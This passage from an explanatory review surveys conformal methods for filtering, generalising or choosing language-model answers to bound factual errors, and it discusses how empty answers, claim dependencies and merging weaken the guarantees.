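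A perfect score would rank every true claim above every false one, so the filter could keep all the true claims. Mohri and Hashimoto tested a perfect score and a random one, along with a simple rule that trusted earlier claims more than later ones. Their two practical scores, GPT-4's stated confidence and frequency scoring, performed somewhere between the perfect and random scores, and frequency scoring looked more promising. Frequency scoring compares each claim with five extra answers. For each answer, GPT-4 gave the claim 1 if the answer supported it, −1 if the answer contradicted it and 0 if the two were unrelated. Many claims tied, so the researchers used the stated confidence to break ties. Neither score can detect a mistake that the model makes confidently every time.

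Chen and colleagues compared such scores with scores from entailment models, small language models trained to judge whether one passage supports another. The entailment models checked each claim against a reference text. On biographies, scores from an entailment model with 184 million parameters matched or beat the confidence scores of general models with up to 8 billion. Chen and colleagues write that this entailment model needed over 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, but the operation counts in their paper give a factor of about 29.

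Larger general models were not reliably better scorers. Results improved with size among Meta's Llama models, worsened among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and showed no clear trend among the small SmolLM2 models. Asking the scorer for a number instead of a yes or no helped, as did averaging several ratings. Asking it to reason step by step did not consistently help.

Chen and colleagues gave the entailment models a reference text meant to contain everything needed for the answer, which Mohri and Hashimoto's filter did not have. A real system has to find such a text first, and for some questions there may be none. Even with the reference text, filtering deleted many true claims at high targets, whichever kind of score it used.

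### Measures that expose empty answers

Chen and colleagues also proposed four measures that don't reward a filter for deleting everything:

- the non-empty rate, which is the share of answers with at least one claim left
- the share of non-empty answers that contain no false claim
- sufficient correctness, which is the share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question
- conditional sufficient correctness, which is the same share among questions whose original answer was sufficient

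If someone asks where Lincoln was born, "Lincoln was the 16th president" is true and non-empty, but it fails the third measure because it doesn't answer the question. The fourth measure separates the filter's failures from the model's. If the original answer never mentioned Lincoln's birthplace, the filter did not remove it.

The first two measures alter the conclusions most in a study of systems that look up information before answering. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered answers from systems that search Wikipedia up to three times, with each search building on the last. They used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, and 60 questions from each of three collections.

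Before filtering, between 56% and 76% of answers contained no unsupported claims, depending on the model and collection. After filtering with a 95% target, that rose to between 95.8% and 97.2%. But only 4.4% to 31.1% of the claims remained, and only 9.7% to 51.4% of answers had any text left.

The high pass rate is weak evidence about the systems, because the theorem nearly fixes it in advance. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 answers at a time, so the threshold for a 95% target was the highest of 30 numbers. The expected pass rate is then 30/31, or 96.8%, by the counting argument. A single answer set each threshold, which also helps explain why the filter deleted so much.

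The score probably contributed too. It measures how similar a claim is to retrieved text that resembles the question, and "born in 1926" and "born in 1936" are about equally similar to a page on Zelma Wilson.

In each test, the same model wrote the answers and judged whether their claims were supported, so it may have accepted some of its own mistakes. But the standard was strict in one respect, because an irrelevant claim counted as a failure even if it was true.

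### What the user actually sees

Suppose 96% of all answers pass and only 10% have any text left. Out of 100 answers, 90 are empty and pass automatically. The four failures must all be among the other ten, so 40% of the answers that the user can read contain an unsupported claim. In general,

P(error | non-empty answer) = P(error) / P(non-empty answer) ≤ α / P(non-empty answer).

With a 95% target and 10% of answers non-empty, the guarantee allows errors in up to half of the answers that contain anything.

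GPT-4o-mini came close to this case on Natural Questions, where 96.4% of answers passed and 9.7% were non-empty. Dividing the 3.6% that failed by the 9.7% that were non-empty gives an error rate of about 37% among non-empty answers. Rehman and Yeh report a lower rate, 28%, probably because they averaged it over 100 random splits of the data, so a split with one non-empty answer counted as much as a split with ten.

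Their results for GPT-4o-mini show how differently a stricter target can work on two collections:

| Target | Natural Questions: non-empty answers | Fully supported among these | TriviaQA: non-empty answers | Fully supported among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| 85% | 46.4% | 74.3% | 84.9% | 86.4% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

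A stricter target made the surviving answers more reliable on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. On Natural Questions, it removed most answers and left the rest about as unreliable as before. The overall pass rate rose with the target on both collections, so readers could not detect this difference from that rate alone.

### When one claim depends on another

Deleting claims can also make the remaining text misleading. One problem in Mohri and Hashimoto's MATH examples asks for the sum of all integers x for which |x| + 1 > 7 and |x + 1| ≤ 7. The integers are −8 and −7, so the answer is −15. GPT-4 simplified both conditions correctly but then chose −7 and 7, and answered 0. At a 90% target, the filter deleted the statement that −7 and 7 meet both conditions but kept the statement that they add up to 0. Each remaining sentence is true by itself, but the reader still gets the wrong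 answer.

The merging step can also introduce problems. GPT-4's biography of the Indian para-athlete Sharad Kumar said that he had polio as a child and took up the high jump despite this. The filter removed the claim about polio, but the merged text still says that he pursued his passion "despite his condition". It also introduces his 2021 Paralympic medal with "Most notably", a judgement that was not in the original. These slips are harmless, but the guarantee for the finished text assumes that merging adds nothing. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list of kept claims so they can check the prose against it.

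Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, proposed a fix for reasoning problems. They require each step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the earlier steps that remain. GPT-4o draws a graph of which steps depend on which. As the threshold rises, the filter removes low-scoring steps and everything that depends on them. Calibration uses the point at which each solution stops being both correct and properly supported.

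The researchers also improved the scores by combining each step's score with the median score of the steps that depend on it. A step is rated safer if the model assigns high confidence to the steps that follow from it.

On the MATH solutions from the 2024 study, the new filter reached 90% correctness under the stricter definition while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% correctness while keeping nearly 90%. The original filter missed its targets under this definition. However, the new filter did not make solutions more complete. At a 90% target, 64% of each filter's error-free outputs included the correct final answer.

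The better-connected text was a more useful starting point. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. GPT's original error rate on these problems was 28%. When it started from solutions filtered at a 95% target, the error rate fell to 10% with the new filter but only to 26% with the old one. The completed solutions contain new text, so the guarantee no longer covers them.

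The repair needs text that contains a chain of reasoning. When the researchers tried it on biographies, the graphs made no sense and contained loops, because facts such as a person's birthplace and profession do not follow from one another. GPT-4o also had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions. The guarantee still holds with a poor graph if people judge the filtered solutions directly, but the less laborious labelling method relies on the graph being right.

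### Making claims vaguer

Under the 2024 theory, a model unsure whether Lincoln was born in Kentucky could say instead that he was born in the United States. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter is a crude version of this, because it can only keep the claim about Kentucky or remove it.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) adds options between keeping a claim and deleting it. When a claim's score is too low, the method asks the model for a series of increasingly vague versions and a confidence score for each. It uses the most specific version that scores above the threshold, and deletes the claim only if none does.

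To compare this with deletion, they needed a measure of how much information a claim contains. They used

I(c) = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that type).

The public database Wikidata listed about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. "Is a person" scores zero, so this measure would not reward the filler in the answer about Donovan Mitchell.

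Goren and colleagues tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on biographies and on questions about 38 other subjects. They measured the share of false claims across different amounts of retained information. Making claims vaguer instead of deleting them improved this combined measure by 20.7% on average for biographies and 13.2% for the other questions.

Answers can still become too vague. In a demonstration with advice instead of facts, the model had to explain why a friend had stopped replying after an argument. At a high threshold, its answer included "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion," which is almost certainly true but doesn't help the person asking.

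This method also has a weaker guarantee. It aims to keep the share of false claims close to a chosen level, with high probability over the choice of calibration data, so an answer can still contain errors. The biographies in these tests averaged about 50 claims before any changes, so even a 5% error rate would leave two or three false claims in a typical one. The proof also assumes that individual claims are exchangeable, which is doubtful because claims about the same obscure person are often wrong together.

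Goren and colleagues checked the merging step by using language-model judges to compare 500 merged answers with the claims that went into them. By this check, 95.6% of the claims survived intact and only 0.2% were distorted. That is reassuring for a limit on the share of false claims, but less so for a guarantee about whole answers, since the 46 distorted claims could have affected up to 9% of the answers. The check also didn't cover whether the merged text contained new claims.

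### Choosing among whole answers

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) avoids editing answers. Its system generates 20 answers to each question and scores each claim assuming the claims before it are correct. It multiplies the claim scores to score the whole answer, discards answers below a threshold, and picks one of the rest at random. The user gets either a complete answer or an "I don't know" response.

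Declining to answer is always one of the options. In the experiments it had a starting weight of 10%, and the 20 answers shared the other 90%, or 4.5% each. If five answers pass the threshold, their combined weight is 22.5%, and the system declines with probability 10 / (10 + 22.5), or about 31%. If only one passes, the probability is 69%. Even when all 20 pass, the system declines 10% of the time.

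This method keeps the original kind of guarantee for whole answers and counts declining to answer as correct. The exact version applies when the system chooses from a fixed number of sampled answers, as it did in the tests. Calibration takes more work than before, because someone has to label all 20 answers to each question.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared their method, which chooses whole answers, with a version of Mohri and Hashimoto's deletion filter that treated each sentence as a claim. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers, GPT-4o scored the claims, and GPT-5.4 labelled the claims and judged how useful the results were. On MATH, the deletion filter left a large share of solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. Choosing whole answers produced more complete solutions at these targets, even with refusals counted as incomplete. When this method did answer, its solutions became more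 complete as the target rose.

When the new method returned a biography, GPT-5.4 rated it more complete and more helpful than one filtered by deletion. Deletion scored higher when refusals were included, because GPT-5.4 rated a heavily cut biography above none. The new method's biographies were also slightly more likely to contain an error. If Llama has little information about a person, all 20 attempts may contain a mistake, which leaves the method no correct one to choose.
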